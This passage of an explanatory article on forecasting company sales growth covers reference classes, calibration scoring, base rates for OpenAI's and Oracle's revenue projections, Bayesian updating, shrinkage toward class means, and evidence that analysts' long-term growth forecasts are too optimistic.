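When Theising applied this to the manufacturer 3M with 2018 as the starting year, there were 109,792 candidates, and each of the three lists had about 366 names. The final class had 1,074 members, only about two dozen fewer than the lists' combined total, so almost every member resembled 3M on only one component.

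### How to grade a reference class

A reference class produces a whole distribution of possible growth rates, while the company ends up with a single one. To compare them, researchers use the probability integral transform (PIT), the share of the forecast distribution at or below the actual outcome. Here is an invented class of 20 firms, with their growth in sales over one year, in order:

−30%, −18%, −11%, −7%, −4%, −2%, 0%, 1%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 7%, 9%, 11%, 14%, 17%, 22%, 28%, 41%, 75%

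If our company then grows by 10%, the PIT is 13/20 = 0.65, because 13 of the 20 firms grew by that much or less. The calculation is the same as for a forecast's percentile, with the actual result in place of the forecast.

You can't tell from one PIT value whether the class was a good one. If our company is like the other 20, its growth is equally likely to land in any of the 21 gaps below, between and above theirs. Over thousands of forecasts, the PIT values should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5.

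Different patterns of uneven PIT values point to different faults. If the classes are too narrow, companies' results often fall beyond the ends of the distribution, and the values pile up near 0 and 1. If the classes are too wide, the values bunch in the middle. If the past firms grew faster than today's companies, too many values are near 0.

### The backtest

Theising ran each method on American companies from 1950 to 2019, as if forecasting at the time. For every company and year with enough data, Theising built a reference class from earlier cases and recorded the PIT of the growth that followed. Each version of a method produced between 100,000 and 300,000 PIT values.

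The score compares these PIT values with a perfectly even spread at nine quantiles: 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%. For example, if half of the values are below 0.52, the median is off by 0.02. The score is the sum of the nine gaps, so 0 is perfect. Dividing it by nine gives the average gap, which is easier to interpret in percentage points. The table shows the best version of each method.

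| Reference class | Score, 1 year | Average miss, 1 year (points) | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry | 0.0653 | 0.73 | 1.58 | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Same size class | 0.0516 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Whole market | 0.0454 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.59 | 3.16 |
| Best single variable | 0.0157 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Several variables, ranks only | 0.0065 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
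| Several variables, principal components | 0.0045 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Over one year, the whole-market class misses by only half a percentage point on average. When it implies that 10% of companies will beat some growth rate, the true share is typically about 9.5% or 10.5%. The best combination reduces the average miss to a twentieth of a point. Over ten years, the whole-market class misses by more than 3 points on average, so the choice of method matters more.

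The best single variable at every horizon was a past change in operating margin, measured over the previous six years for one-year forecasts and the previous ten for five-year forecasts. Past sales growth also did well in combinations. The best combinations used principal components of the current figures along with growth and margin changes from the past one to five years. For ten-year forecasts, the best combinations no longer included share-price measures, perhaps because share prices mostly reflect expectations for the near future.

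Union was the best way to combine variables at every horizon. Theising sees this as support for the outside view, because cases that are only superficially similar gave better forecasts than a narrow focus on what makes a company special. Another explanation is that union produces a more varied class and the score doesn't penalise variety.

Long histories were not always necessary. At one year, a class based on beta and the price-earnings ratio scored 0.0158 with a five-year window, almost equal to the score of the best single variable, which needed 36 years of data.

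### Why a good score is not enough

The PIT score measures calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A reference class can be well calibrated and still contain almost no information about the company being forecast.

Suppose a market has 50 water utilities, whose sales grow by 0% to 4% a year, and 50 start-ups, whose sales grow by 20% to 40%. If the next year follows the same pattern, using the whole market as the class gives the utilities PIT values between 0 and 0.5 and the start-ups values between 0.5 and 1. Together these values are spread evenly, so the score is nearly perfect, as it is with separate classes for utilities and start-ups. But if an analyst forecasts 10% growth for a utility, which no utility has ever achieved, the forecast looks ordinary against the whole market because it is at the 50th percentile.

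Real data show the same problem on a smaller scale. Small companies are much more likely than big ones to grow very fast, yet size classes scored worse than the whole market at one year. Past margin changes did well in the backtest, but that doesn't prove they predict growth. Firms chosen by the last digits of their phone numbers would be random samples of the market, and would score about as well as the market itself.

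The missing quality is sharpness, which is how narrow a forecast distribution is. In the imaginary market, the utilities' class spans 4 points and the whole market spans 40. Theising didn't score sharpness. Some scoring rules reward calibration and sharpness together, but they compare methods fairly only on the same set of forecasts. In Theising's comparison, each set of variables covered a different set of companies, because companies often lack some of the figures. For example, more than half of the cases have no ten-year record of past growth.

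That difference also weakens the comparison Theising did make. A method that needs the change in margin over six years excludes every company without six years of accounts from both the classes and the test, so some of its advantage may come from using older, steadier firms. The tests also cover different years, because one-year forecasts can begin in 1955 with a 5-year window but not until 1980 with a 30-year window. The ten-year test with a 30-year window covers growth only from 1989 to 2019, which is three non-overlapping decades. The hundreds of thousands of PIT values therefore provide far less evidence than the same number of independent values would.

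Theising also tried 67,420 combinations of variables and settings for each horizon on the same data. Principal components accounted for 37,200 of them, single variables for 324 and the whole market for four. Every score depends partly on luck, which probably raised the best of 37,200 scores more than the best of four. Each forecast used only earlier data, but Theising chose the winning method using results from all the years. A fairer check would choose the method using forecasts up to, say, 2000 and score it on later years.

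Luck could easily decide the order at the top of the table, where the three best versions at one year scored 0.0045, 0.0046 and 0.0047. Theising did not test whether any of the differences are statistically significant and does not know what score would be good enough in practice. Another measure of evenness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, uses the largest gap anywhere in the distribution. On that measure the method with ranks only beats principal components at one year, with 0.72 against 1.20. But the statistic grows with the number of forecasts, which differs between the methods, so this comparison isn't reliable either.

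Luck is less likely to explain the wide gap between the whole market and the best single variable. The five next-best single variables at one year were also past changes in margin, over periods from three to ten years, with scores from 0.0159 to 0.0202. These measures overlap, so they aren't five separate confirmations, but luck alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

The tester picks the reference class, so it is easy to find one that supports a conclusion already reached. A simple protection is to choose several sensible classes before seeing the forecast, for example one based on size, one on recent margins and one on industry, and to report the forecast's percentile in each. If it is near the 95th percentile in all of them, the choice of class hardly matters. If it ranges from the 50th to the 95th, the tester has to explain which class fits the company best and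 why.

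## What does a forecast's place in the distribution show, and how far should it be moved?

Theising and colleagues compared analysts' forecasts of one-year sales growth for 3M and Amazon, from a 2018 base, with distributions of past growth. Each company's reference class consisted of its nearest neighbours by change in operating margin over the previous six years, the best single variable for one-year forecasts.

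The 15 growth forecasts for 3M ran from −2.35% to 3.26%. The median growth in 3M's class was 3.33%, slightly above the highest forecast. The researchers concluded that the inside and outside views agreed and that 3M was an average company on both. The 43 forecasts for Amazon ran from 13.93% to 22.82%, between the 77th and 88th percentiles of its class. About 12% of the firms in the class had grown faster than the highest forecast, and the researchers thought the analysts ought to have good reasons for such optimism.

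### What the two companies reported

3M (2020) reported that its sales fell 1.9%, from $32.8 billion in 2018 to $32.1 billion in 2019. Amazon (2020) reported that its sales rose 20.4% over the same period, from $232.9 billion to $280.5 billion.

These figures include inflation, while the growth rates in the two classes don't. US consumer prices rose by about 2% in 2019, so 3M's sales fell by 3.8% in real terms and Amazon's rose by 18.1%. The forecasts probably need the same adjustment, because analysts normally forecast in ordinary dollars and Theising and colleagues don't mention adjusting for inflation. The percentiles below are estimates from the five-point bands in which the researchers published the distributions.

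| | 3M | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | −2.4% to 3.3% | 13.9% to 22.8% |
| Percentiles, unadjusted | 29th to 50th | 77th to 88th |
| Forecasts after 2% inflation | −4.3% to 1.2% | 11.7% to 20.4% |
| Percentiles, adjusted | 23rd to 41st | 72nd to 86th |
| Reported growth | −1.9% | 20.4% |
| Reported growth after inflation | −3.8% | 18.1% |
| Percentile of the result | 24th | 83rd |

Adjusting for two points of inflation lowers 3M's forecasts by six to nine percentiles but Amazon's by only two to five, because far more firms grow by about 0% than by about 20%. Mixing real and nominal figures therefore distorts a forecast's percentile most in the middle of the distribution, where it can make an ordinary forecast look pessimistic.

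Both results fell within the analysts' range, and the least accurate analyst did better than the class median. For 3M, the worst forecast missed by 5.1 points after inflation and the class median by 7.2. For Amazon, the worst forecast missed by 6.4 points and the class median by 14.4. Two companies are too few to show that analysts beat base rates in general. The comparison may also overstate the analysts' skill, because Theising and colleagues do not give the dates of the forecasts, and an analyst who forecasts 2019 sales in October 2019 has already seen half the year's results.

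The highest and lowest analyst forecasts for 3M were only 5.6 percentage points apart. Theising and colleagues warn that investors could mistake such agreement for certainty. Half of the firms in the class had growth below −3.5% or above 11.8%. The gap between forecasts measures how much analysts disagree, and they can agree closely about a company whose sales are hard to predict.

### Why a high percentile is not always a fault

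A fair set of forecasts can average above the 50th percentile, because growth rates are skewed upward and the mean of such a class lies above its median. Suppose five similar firms grew by 0%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 38%. The median is 4% and the mean is 10%. For a sixth firm, a forecast of 4% will usually be closer than a forecast of 10%, but it will miss by more if the firm grows as fast as the fastest one. If the sixth firm is equally likely to match any of the five, the expected squared error is 200 for a forecast of 10% and 236 for a forecast of 4%. An analyst who wants to minimize squared error should forecast the mean, even though four of the five firms grew more slowly.

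In Theising and colleagues' data on all US firms, the trimmed mean of one-year growth, 10.6%, is at about the 63rd percentile. The mean is at about the 58th percentile over three years, the 56th over five and the 54th over ten. A set of one-year forecasts that averages around the 63rd percentile may therefore be unbiased. The untrimmed mean, 115.7%, is above the 88th percentile and is not a sensible forecast for a typical firm. Analysts rarely say whether they are forecasting a mean, a median or the single most likely figure, so a tester has to choose one and apply it throughout.

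Good forecasts should also vary less than outcomes, and so bunch around the middle of the distribution. An outcome is the forecast plus a surprise. If the forecaster has used the available information well, the surprises are unrelated to the forecasts, so the variance of outcomes equals the variance of forecasts plus the variance of surprises.

The lower the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the more tightly the forecasts should bunch. If it is 0.3, the best possible forecasts have only 0.3 times the spread of outcomes. In a bell-shaped class, four out of five of these forecasts would lie between the 35th and 65th percentiles, compared with the 22nd and 78th for a correlation of 0.6. The percentiles of actual outcomes (their PIT values) should spread evenly from 0 to 1, but if the percentiles of the forecasts do so too, the forecasts are much too bold unless analysts can predict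 perfectly.

An extreme forecast may still be right because the analyst knows something that the class doesn't reflect. In the last quarter of 2019, sales in 3M's health care division were 25.4% higher than a year earlier. Only about one firm in twelve in 3M's class grew that fast over a year. Acquisitions added 26 points, while underlying sales fell slightly. An analyst who knew that 3M had completed the acquisitions could have forecast the division's growth quite accurately.

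A percentile indicates how much evidence a forecast needs, but it can't by itself distinguish that analyst from one who is merely enthusiastic. The analysts behind the 43 Amazon forecasts had all read the same accounts and listened to the same managers, so the forecasts are not 43 separate pieces of evidence.

### OpenAI and the 9.5 standard deviations

OpenAI projected that its sales would grow 108% a year, to $145 billion in 2029. Mauboussin and Callahan put that growth rate about 9.5 standard deviations above the mean for 18,897 past five-year periods, none of which matched it.

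Under a bell curve, an outcome 9.5 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about one in a billion trillion. That figure isn't credible, because real growth rates have fatter tails. At 55% a year, 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, the bell curve already understates the chance of faster growth more than 300-fold, and the record doesn't show how large the error is at 9.5.

The number of standard deviations also depends on the scale, because percentages stretch the upper end of the distribution. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are equal moves, the projection is roughly 7 standard deviations above the mean. This makes the bell-curve probability of the same forecast billions of times higher than on the percentage scale.

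It is safer to say only that no company in the record had matched the forecast. That doesn't make the probability zero, so a forecaster needs a way to turn "never in N cases" into a small probability.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Mauboussin and Callahan mention two rules. One is the rule of three, which sets an upper limit of about 3/N on the probability of an event that has not happened in any of N independent cases. If the event has probability p in each case, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ᴺ. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher, the chance would be below 5%, and a record without the event would be surprising. The true probability could be far below the limit.

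Laplace's rule gives an estimate instead of a limit. It assumes that, before seeing any data, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes in N cases, the estimate is (s + 1)/(N + 2), or 1/(N + 2) with no successes.

Both rules treat the cases as independent, but the 18,897 periods overlap and come from only 2,229 companies. Without overlap, there would be about a fifth as many periods. Counting each company once would understate the number of independent cases, because a company's growth in the 1960s reveals little about its growth in the 2000s.

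| What counts as one case | N | 3/N | 1/(N + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five-year period | 18,897 | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| Periods that do not overlap (approximate) | 3,779 | 0.079% | 0.026% |
| Each company once | 2,229 | 0.135% | 0.045% |

Mauboussin and Callahan report that both rules give less than 0.1%. This is true for the full count, but counting each company only once raises the upper limit more than eightfold, to one in 743, or about 0.13%.

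Neither rule uses the size of the forecast. If no company has ever grown by 108% a year, none has grown by 1,000% either, so both outcomes get the same probability. The rules also give higher probabilities when there is less data, so a narrower class makes a forecast look more likely simply because it has fewer cases. If none of the 350 software cases in the follow-up study reached 108%, Laplace's rule gives 0.28%, more than fifty times the figure for the full count.

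### Looking for precedents one by one

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, took a different approach to a slightly earlier target, OpenAI's projection of $100 billion in sales in 2028. To reach that target, sales of $13 billion in 2025 would have to grow 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. Epoch AI looked for American companies that had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales in the past fifty years, leaving out growth that came mainly from acquisitions. It found seven that had done so within a decade. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took five years, which is still longer than the three in OpenAI's projection.

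This list shows how fast successful companies grew but not how often companies succeed, because it omits those that reached $10 billion and then stalled. Epoch AI's other list gives some indication of that rate. It includes four companies that went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion within three years: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Only Google went on to $100 billion, and the others have not passed $40 billion. The search for these companies relied largely on questions to AI models, with some manual checks, so it may have missed cases.

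The most hopeful precedent is Nvidia. Almost all of its growth came in two years, in each of which sales slightly more than doubled, from a starting base of about $28 billion. Epoch AI found only two other companies that had doubled their sales in a year from above $10 billion, Gilead Sciences in 2014 and Cheniere in 2022. Both doubled because of a temporary boost, Gilead from a new hepatitis C drug and Cheniere from a spike in gas prices, and their sales then levelled off and declined.

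Epoch AI also tried an inside view. If AI made all work that people can do remotely 10% more productive, and OpenAI captured 10% of the gain, its sales could reach about $220 billion. That is a fifth of a $110 trillion world economy, multiplied by 10% and then by 10% again. Halving both percentages gives $55 billion, which would miss the target. Epoch AI calls the inputs speculative and concludes that OpenAI would probably fall short.

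### Updating the estimate as results arrive

Mauboussin and Callahan recommend using the base rate as a starting belief and revising it as results come in. Bayes' theorem gives the exact method. If A is the outcome in question and B is the new evidence,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

P(A) is the starting belief that A will happen, and P(A | B) is that belief after seeing evidence B. P(B | A) is the chance of seeing B if A is going to happen.

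About 14.5% of firms increase their sales by more than 20% a year for five years. Suppose an ordinary company has just signed a large contract, and that 40% of firms that go on to grow this fast had such a contract, compared with 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 similar firms, 145 will grow this fast, 58 of them with a contract. Of the other 855, about 86 will have one. So the chance that a firm with a contract will grow this fast is 58/144, or about 40%, which is nearly three times the original 14.5% but still less than half.

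The theorem can't work with a starting belief of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so Mauboussin and Callahan need the zero-count rules. They name two pieces of evidence in OpenAI's favour. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and 28 for Instagram, though many of its users pay nothing. OpenAI also expected its sales to grow by about 250% in 2025, to $13 billion.

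The 2025 result could be strong or fairly weak evidence, depending on how often other companies of OpenAI's size have such a year, which Mauboussin and Callahan don't report. If we start from Laplace's estimate for distinct companies, 0.045%, and assume that half of all companies able to average 108% for five years would begin with a year like OpenAI's, the probability that OpenAI is such a company rises to about 2% if one in a hundred of the others also had such a year, and to about 18% if only one in a thousand did. Someone with a database of company accounts could look up this base rate.

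Mauboussin and Callahan instead measure growth from 2025, when OpenAI had sales of $13 billion. OpenAI also projected sales of $200 billion in 2030, which would require growth of 72.7% a year. None of the nearly 3,700 periods that began with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion reached that rate, and neither did any of the more than 16,400 that began above $6.5 billion. But this method ignores how fast OpenAI had grown before 2025. Since sales growth persists a little, the estimate is slightly too pessimistic.

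OpenAI's results for 2026 are mixed. Third-quarter sales were almost three times those of a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), but annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). OpenAI calculates annualized revenue from current subscriptions plus a projection of customers' usage, so it is partly a forecast too.

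If first-quarter sales fell between those of the quarters before and after, these reports imply sales of roughly $33 billion to $36 billion for 2026, above the $30 billion or so implied by the projection Epoch AI examined. OpenAI can therefore be well ahead of its 2025 projection while missing its latest internal target. To reach $145 billion in 2029, its sales would now need to grow a little more than fourfold in three years, or about 60% a year. Nvidia grew about fourfold in two years from a similar base. With one precedent, the base rate is still low, but the original estimate of less than a tenth of a percent is out of date.

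A tester also has to know whether a missed goal was a forecast or a stretch target, because a company that misses a stretch target has not necessarily made a bad forecast. After a report of missed revenue goals at OpenAI in April 2026, the technology analyst Gene Munster pointed out that the goals might have been the company's own projections or more ambitious stretch targets (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*). Munster's firm owns a stake in OpenAI, so his opinion is not neutral.

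OpenAI's rival Anthropic has grown even faster. Its quarterly sales rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion (more than $5 billion annualized) to $17 billion (Fortune, November 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*). Its quarterly growth rate has since fallen from over 140% to about 47% (The Straits Times), but even 47% a quarter would multiply sales by 4.7 if it lasted a year. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so their totals are not strictly comparable.

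Anyone who had applied past base rates to Anthropic in 2025 would have given this result almost no chance. But people discuss Anthropic because it grew so fast, and they pay less attention to the many young companies that hoped to grow that fast and failed. A single success also changes a base rate only slightly. If one more company were added to the 2,229 and grew 108% a year for five years, Laplace's estimate for the next one would rise from 0.045% to 0.09%.

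In the follow-up to the OpenAI study, Morgan Stanley stresses that base rates change over time and that past results do not make OpenAI's projection unachievable. It notes in OpenAI's favour that companies built on software and other intangibles have grown quickly. It answers the argument that AI is a groundbreaking technology by pointing out that there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950. The record already includes companies that sold computers, mobile phones and internet services, and none of them grew by 108% a year from a similar size. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that AI will spread and earn money about as fast as earlier technologies did.

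### When the forecast is for part of a company

Oracle told investors in October 2025 that its cloud revenue would grow from $10 billion in the year to May 2025 to $166 billion in the year to May 2030, or 75% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan found no company with starting sales of $5.6 billion or more that had grown that fast for five years. Among companies that started with $8 billion to $12 billion, growth averaged 5.7% a year, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

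They acknowledge that they are comparing a division with whole firms. The cloud business made up 17% of Oracle's total sales of $57.4 billion. If all its other sales stayed flat, the cloud forecast would imply growth of about 30% a year for Oracle as a whole. That is far less extreme than 75%, but still exceptional for a company of that size. Among the world's largest companies, only about 1% of those that started with sales above $50 billion grew by more than 20% a year over five years, after inflation. Other fast-growing divisions inside large companies would be a better comparison, but databases of company accounts rarely have consistent records of them.

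Oracle's forecast also rests on signed contracts, which a typical company in the class lacks. Mauboussin and Callahan agree that these contracts justify a higher probability than the base rate, but warn that customers may fail to pay and construction may run late. The main customer, OpenAI, is a particular worry. Roytburg reports that OpenAI has a $300 billion data-centre deal with Oracle and total computing commitments of about $600 billion, which make sense only if its revenue roughly doubles each year. Oracle's shares fell about 5% after the April report that OpenAI had missed its goals. Oracle's forecast therefore depends partly on OpenAI's, because OpenAI's ability to pay for the contract depends on its projected revenue growth.

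### Moving a forecast toward the class mean

Bayes' theorem revises the probability of one outcome. Investors more often need a single growth rate, and Kahneman and Tversky's five-step correction produces one. Theising and colleagues summarize the steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar cases.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, or estimate it.
3. Make an inside forecast from the details of the case.
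4. Assess how predictable the outcome is. The correlation between the expert's forecasts and the outcomes can serve as the measure.
5. Move the inside forecast toward the mean of the class.

The less predictable the outcome, the further the forecast moves. With r for the correlation, the last step is

corrected forecast = class mean + r × (forecast − class mean)

If r is 0, the expert's forecast contains no information and the class mean replaces it. If r is 1, the forecast stays as it is. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage.

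Suppose an analyst forecasts that a company's sales will grow by 20% a year for five years. The mean for all US firms in Theising and colleagues' data is 5.75%. With an assumed r of 0.3,

5.75% + 0.3 × (20% − 5.75%) = 10.0%

The correction moves the forecast from about the 85th percentile to the 70th. The company still looks likely to grow faster than most, but only half as fast as the analyst thought. The result depends heavily on r. It would be 7.2% with r at 0.1 and 14.3% with r at 0.6.

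This calculation treats 20% as a real growth rate. If the analyst included inflation of 3%, the real forecast is 16.5% and the correction lowers it to 9.0%. Adding inflation back gives about 12.2%, more than two points above the answer that ignores inflation.

### When the formula goes wrong

The formula is exact only if the average forecast equals the class mean and the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky developed it for intuitive forecasts, which tend to be as extreme as the evidence they come from. An analyst who has already allowed for uncertainty will make more moderate forecasts, and shrinking them by r would adjust for the same uncertainty twice.

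The general version comes from linear regression:

corrected forecast = mean outcome + b × (forecast − mean forecast)

where b is r multiplied by the standard deviation of outcomes and divided by the standard deviation of forecasts. If r is 0.3 and outcomes vary twice as much as forecasts, b is 0.6. This version also corrects any average optimism, because it measures each forecast against the average forecast.

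For the five invented firms from the first section, forecasts averaged 10% and growth 7%, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two. With a class mean of 6%, Kahneman and Tversky's formula reduces the mean squared error from 17 to 7.9. The regression version, with b at 0.56, reduces it to 6.1, but it was fitted to the same five results used to measure its error. A fair test would estimate b from earlier years.

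Shrinking the forecasts for 3M and Amazon with r at 0.3 would have made both worse. The midpoint of the 3M range missed by 2.3 points after inflation, and shrinkage would have raised the error to 6.4 points. For Amazon, the error would have risen from 2.0 points to 9.8. This is probably because 0.3 is too low for one-year forecasts, since an analyst may already know about orders, new warehouses and several months of sales.

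Another weakness is that a straight-line rule can fit thousands of ordinary companies and still fail completely for one unlike nearly all of them. With a class mean of 7% and r of 0.3, the formula turns OpenAI's projection into growth of 37% a year and sales of $18 billion in 2029. OpenAI brought in nearly that much in the second and third quarters of 2026 combined.

### How could r be estimated?

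An analyst's own record is usually too short to give a reliable estimate of the correlation between forecasts and results. An analyst who follows 15 companies has 15 forecasts for any one period. If the true correlation is 0.3, the standard error of an estimate from 15 cases is about 0.24, so the estimate could easily come out at 0.05 or 0.55. The problem is worse for five-year forecasts, because the tester has to wait five years for each new set of results.

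Pooling the forecasts of many analysts gives a large enough sample, but it assumes that this analyst is about as good as the others. The tester should estimate r separately for each horizon and measure, since next year's sales are much easier to predict than five-year earnings growth. Tiny firms with enormous growth rates can distort the correlation, and using logarithms of growth reduces their influence. If the record contains only companies that survived, the result may not apply to companies about to fail.

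An r of 0.3 for five-year sales forecasts is an assumption, but a plausible one. Among the world's 1,000 largest companies, the correlation between growth in one five-year period and the next was 0.19. Anyone could achieve about that by extrapolating past growth, so an analyst who also understands the products and the competition ought to do better.

The right r also depends on the class. In the imaginary market of slow-growing water utilities and fast-growing start-ups, an analyst who can tell the two apart will have a correlation close to 1 across the whole market, even with no idea which utility will grow fastest. Among the utilities alone, the correlation may be close to 0. A tester who shrinks a utility's forecast toward the utilities' mean must therefore use an r measured among utilities. The whole-market r would leave the forecast almost unchanged, although the analyst knows nothing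 about this utility beyond its industry.

Researchers have combined analysts' forecasts with statistical models for decades, but shrinking sales forecasts toward a carefully chosen reference class is a separate step. Theising and colleagues left a test of this step for future work, and Theising did so again in 2024.

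## Are analysts' forecasts too optimistic?

Analysts' long-term growth forecasts are far too high on average, but their last forecasts before a company announces its earnings are more often slightly too low.

### Long-term growth forecasts

Chan and colleagues tested long-term forecasts by ranking American companies at the end of each year on their I/B/E/S consensus long-term forecast and dividing them into five groups. They then measured how fast earnings grew over the next five years at the companies that survived the whole period. Their data run from 1982, when these forecasts became available, to 1998. The table shows the median company in each group. The dividend yield is a year's dividends as a percentage of the share price.

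| Group by forecast | Forecast growth per year | Earnings growth over five years, per year | Forecast minus result (points) | Dividend yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 6.0% | 2.0% | 4.0 | 6.0% |
| Second | 10.2% | 6.5% | 3.7 | 3.4% |
| Third | 12.3% | 6.5% | 5.8 | 2.7% |
| Fourth | 15.1% | 8.0% | 7.1 | 1.5% |
| Highest fifth | 22.4% | 9.5% | 12.9 | 0.1% |

Across all companies, the median forecast was for earnings to grow about 14.5% a year, while median actual growth was about 9%. The true gap is probably wider, because the 9% includes many small companies, which tend to grow faster, while analysts mostly follow larger ones.

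The forecasts in the table were too high in every group, by an average of 6.7 points. They were also too far apart. Analysts expected the highest group to outgrow the lowest by 16.4 points a year, but the actual gap was only 7.5. An extra point of forecast growth therefore went with about 0.46 points of actual growth (7.5 / 16.4).

Each fault needs its own correction. Subtracting 6.7 points from every forecast leaves the highest group at 15.7%, which is still 6.2 points too high, and moves the lowest group to −0.7%, which is 2.7 points too low. The regression correction from the previous section deals with both faults:

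corrected forecast = 6.5% + 0.46 × (forecast − 13.2%)

Here 13.2% is the average forecast of the five groups and 6.5% is their average growth. The corrected forecasts run from 3.2% to 10.7%, and each is within 1.4 points of the group's actual growth. This fit overstates how accurate the correction is, because the slope was estimated from the same ten numbers.

For a single company, 0.46 is probably too high. Chan and colleagues also ran a regression on individual companies that included past sales growth, recent share returns and other predictors. In it, an extra point of forecast growth went with only 0.13 points more earnings growth over five years. That slope isn't directly comparable with 0.46, because it measures what the forecast adds to the other predictors. But all the predictors together, including the forecast, explained only about 2% of the variation in five-year earnings growth.

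The forecasts did better over short periods. In the first year after the ranking, median earnings growth was 18.3% in the highest group and 5.1% in the lowest, which gives a slope of 0.80. Analysts seem to know which companies are growing fast now, but to assume that the fast growth will last longer than it does.

### A rule that needs no analyst

The dividend yield predicted the differences in growth about as well as the analysts did. A shareholder's return comes from dividends and growth. If investors expect about 10% a year from every share, one that pays 6% in dividends needs to grow by only 4%, while one that pays nothing needs to grow by 10%. So of two groups of shares, the one with the lower dividend yield should grow faster, by roughly the difference in yields.

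Under this rule, the highest group should have outgrown the lowest by 5.9 points. The actual gap was 7.5 points, so the rule's error was 1.6 points and the analysts' was 8.9. When Chan and colleagues added the dividend yield to their regression for five-year earnings growth, the coefficient on analysts' forecasts fell from 0.13 to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. The dividend yield's coefficient wasn't significant either, so neither measure was much use for predicting a single company's earnings.

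### The companies that dropped out

The sort probably understates the optimism about the fastest growers, because a larger share of them disappeared. On average, 849 companies in the highest group survived the first year and 526 survived all five, compared with 326 and 251 in the middle group. The median also leaves out about a third of the 526, because they started with a loss.

To include these companies, Chan and colleagues treated each group as a portfolio, as if an investor owned shares in every company and reinvested the money from any that left the market in the rest. Measured this way, earnings grew 11.3% a year in the highest group and 8.0% in the lowest, a gap of only 3.3 points. The slope falls to 0.20.

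The portfolios also change which forecasts look too optimistic, since only the top three groups fell well short of theirs. The lowest group's earnings grew faster than its median forecast of 6.0%, and the second group's growth of 10.7% was about what analysts had expected. This is partly because companies with low forecasts often start from depressed profits, which then recover. The portfolio method has its own weakness, because it puts more and more money into the survivors over time. Both methods show that forecasts are too far apart, but the size of the average optimism depends on how the tester treats losses and failures.

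### What happened to the shares

Companies with very high forecasts have also been poor investments. La Porta reported this in 1996, using data from 1982 to 1991. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo et al., 2019), which La Porta co-wrote, repeated the test with about 20 more years of data. It sorted companies into tenths by long-term forecast every December from 1981 to 2015. Shares in the highest tenth returned 3% on average over the next year, and those in the lowest tenth 15%. The gap in La Porta's original sample was 20 percentage points.

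For the highest tenth, analysts expected earnings growth of 39% a year. Actual growth over five years was 11%, compared with 8% for all other companies. Both actual figures cover only companies that made a profit at the start and at the end, so they leave out the worst disappointments.

The analysts were partly right. The tenth of companies with the highest growth forecasts grew faster than the rest and included a disproportionate share of those whose earnings grew by over 40% a year. Bordalo and colleagues call such companies "Googles" and argue that analysts know where to look for them but greatly exaggerate how many there are, which is the same error as ignoring a base rate.

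Share returns help to show whether investors believed the forecasts. If investors had known that 39% was sales talk, they would have allowed for it in the price and the shares would have earned normal returns. Instead, the shares did badly around the next year's earnings announcements, which suggests that investors were surprised. The return gap is weaker evidence than the growth gap, however. It becomes statistically insignificant after adjusting for the companies' profitability, so part of it may reflect the kind of company in each group.

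### Has the gap closed?

Analysts' forecasts have remained too optimistic despite several attempts to reduce the bias. In *The Accuracy of Analysts' Long-Term Earnings Per Share Growth Rate Forecasts*, Cusatis and Woolridge (2008) examined 20 years of forecasts and found that analysts predicted long-term earnings growth at about twice the growth rate of the economy. One-year forecasts were better but still too high. The number of analysts following a company made no significant difference, as one would expect if analysts make the same error.

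American regulators tightened the rules on brokerage research in the early 2000s. McKinsey's *Equity analysts* (2010) reported that forecasts were still too optimistic and that analysts were still slow to revise them when the economy changed.

The most recent figures also suggest that analysts are too optimistic. Since 1985 analysts have forecast average long-term earnings growth of 13% a year for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but actual growth has been about 7%, according to Lamont's *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*. In May 2026 the forecast reached 20.2%, above its 2000 peak of 18.6% during the technology bubble. Earnings growing at 20.2% a year would be 2.5 times as high after five years, compared with 1.4 times at 7%.

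Nobody can check the 2026 forecast until about 2031. Lamont, who works for an investment firm, gives two reasons for caution. Few analysts still publish long-term forecasts, so the average is now based on fewer opinions. High expectations also sometimes prove correct. Lamont thought Tesla was absurdly overvalued in 2016, but the company's growth over the next five years seemed to justify its price.

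Long-term growth forecasts for the whole market have tended to be higher before decades of slower growth. Ilmanen (2025), in *How Do Investors Form Long-Run Return Expectations?*, compared forecasts for large American companies with growth in the decades before and after. Forecasts tended to be higher after a decade of fast growth (a correlation of 0.2), but fast decades tended to be followed by slow ones (−0.3). The correlation between forecasts and the next decade's growth was −0.5. These correlations are imprecise because the forecasts go back only to the early 1980s and cover about four separate decades.

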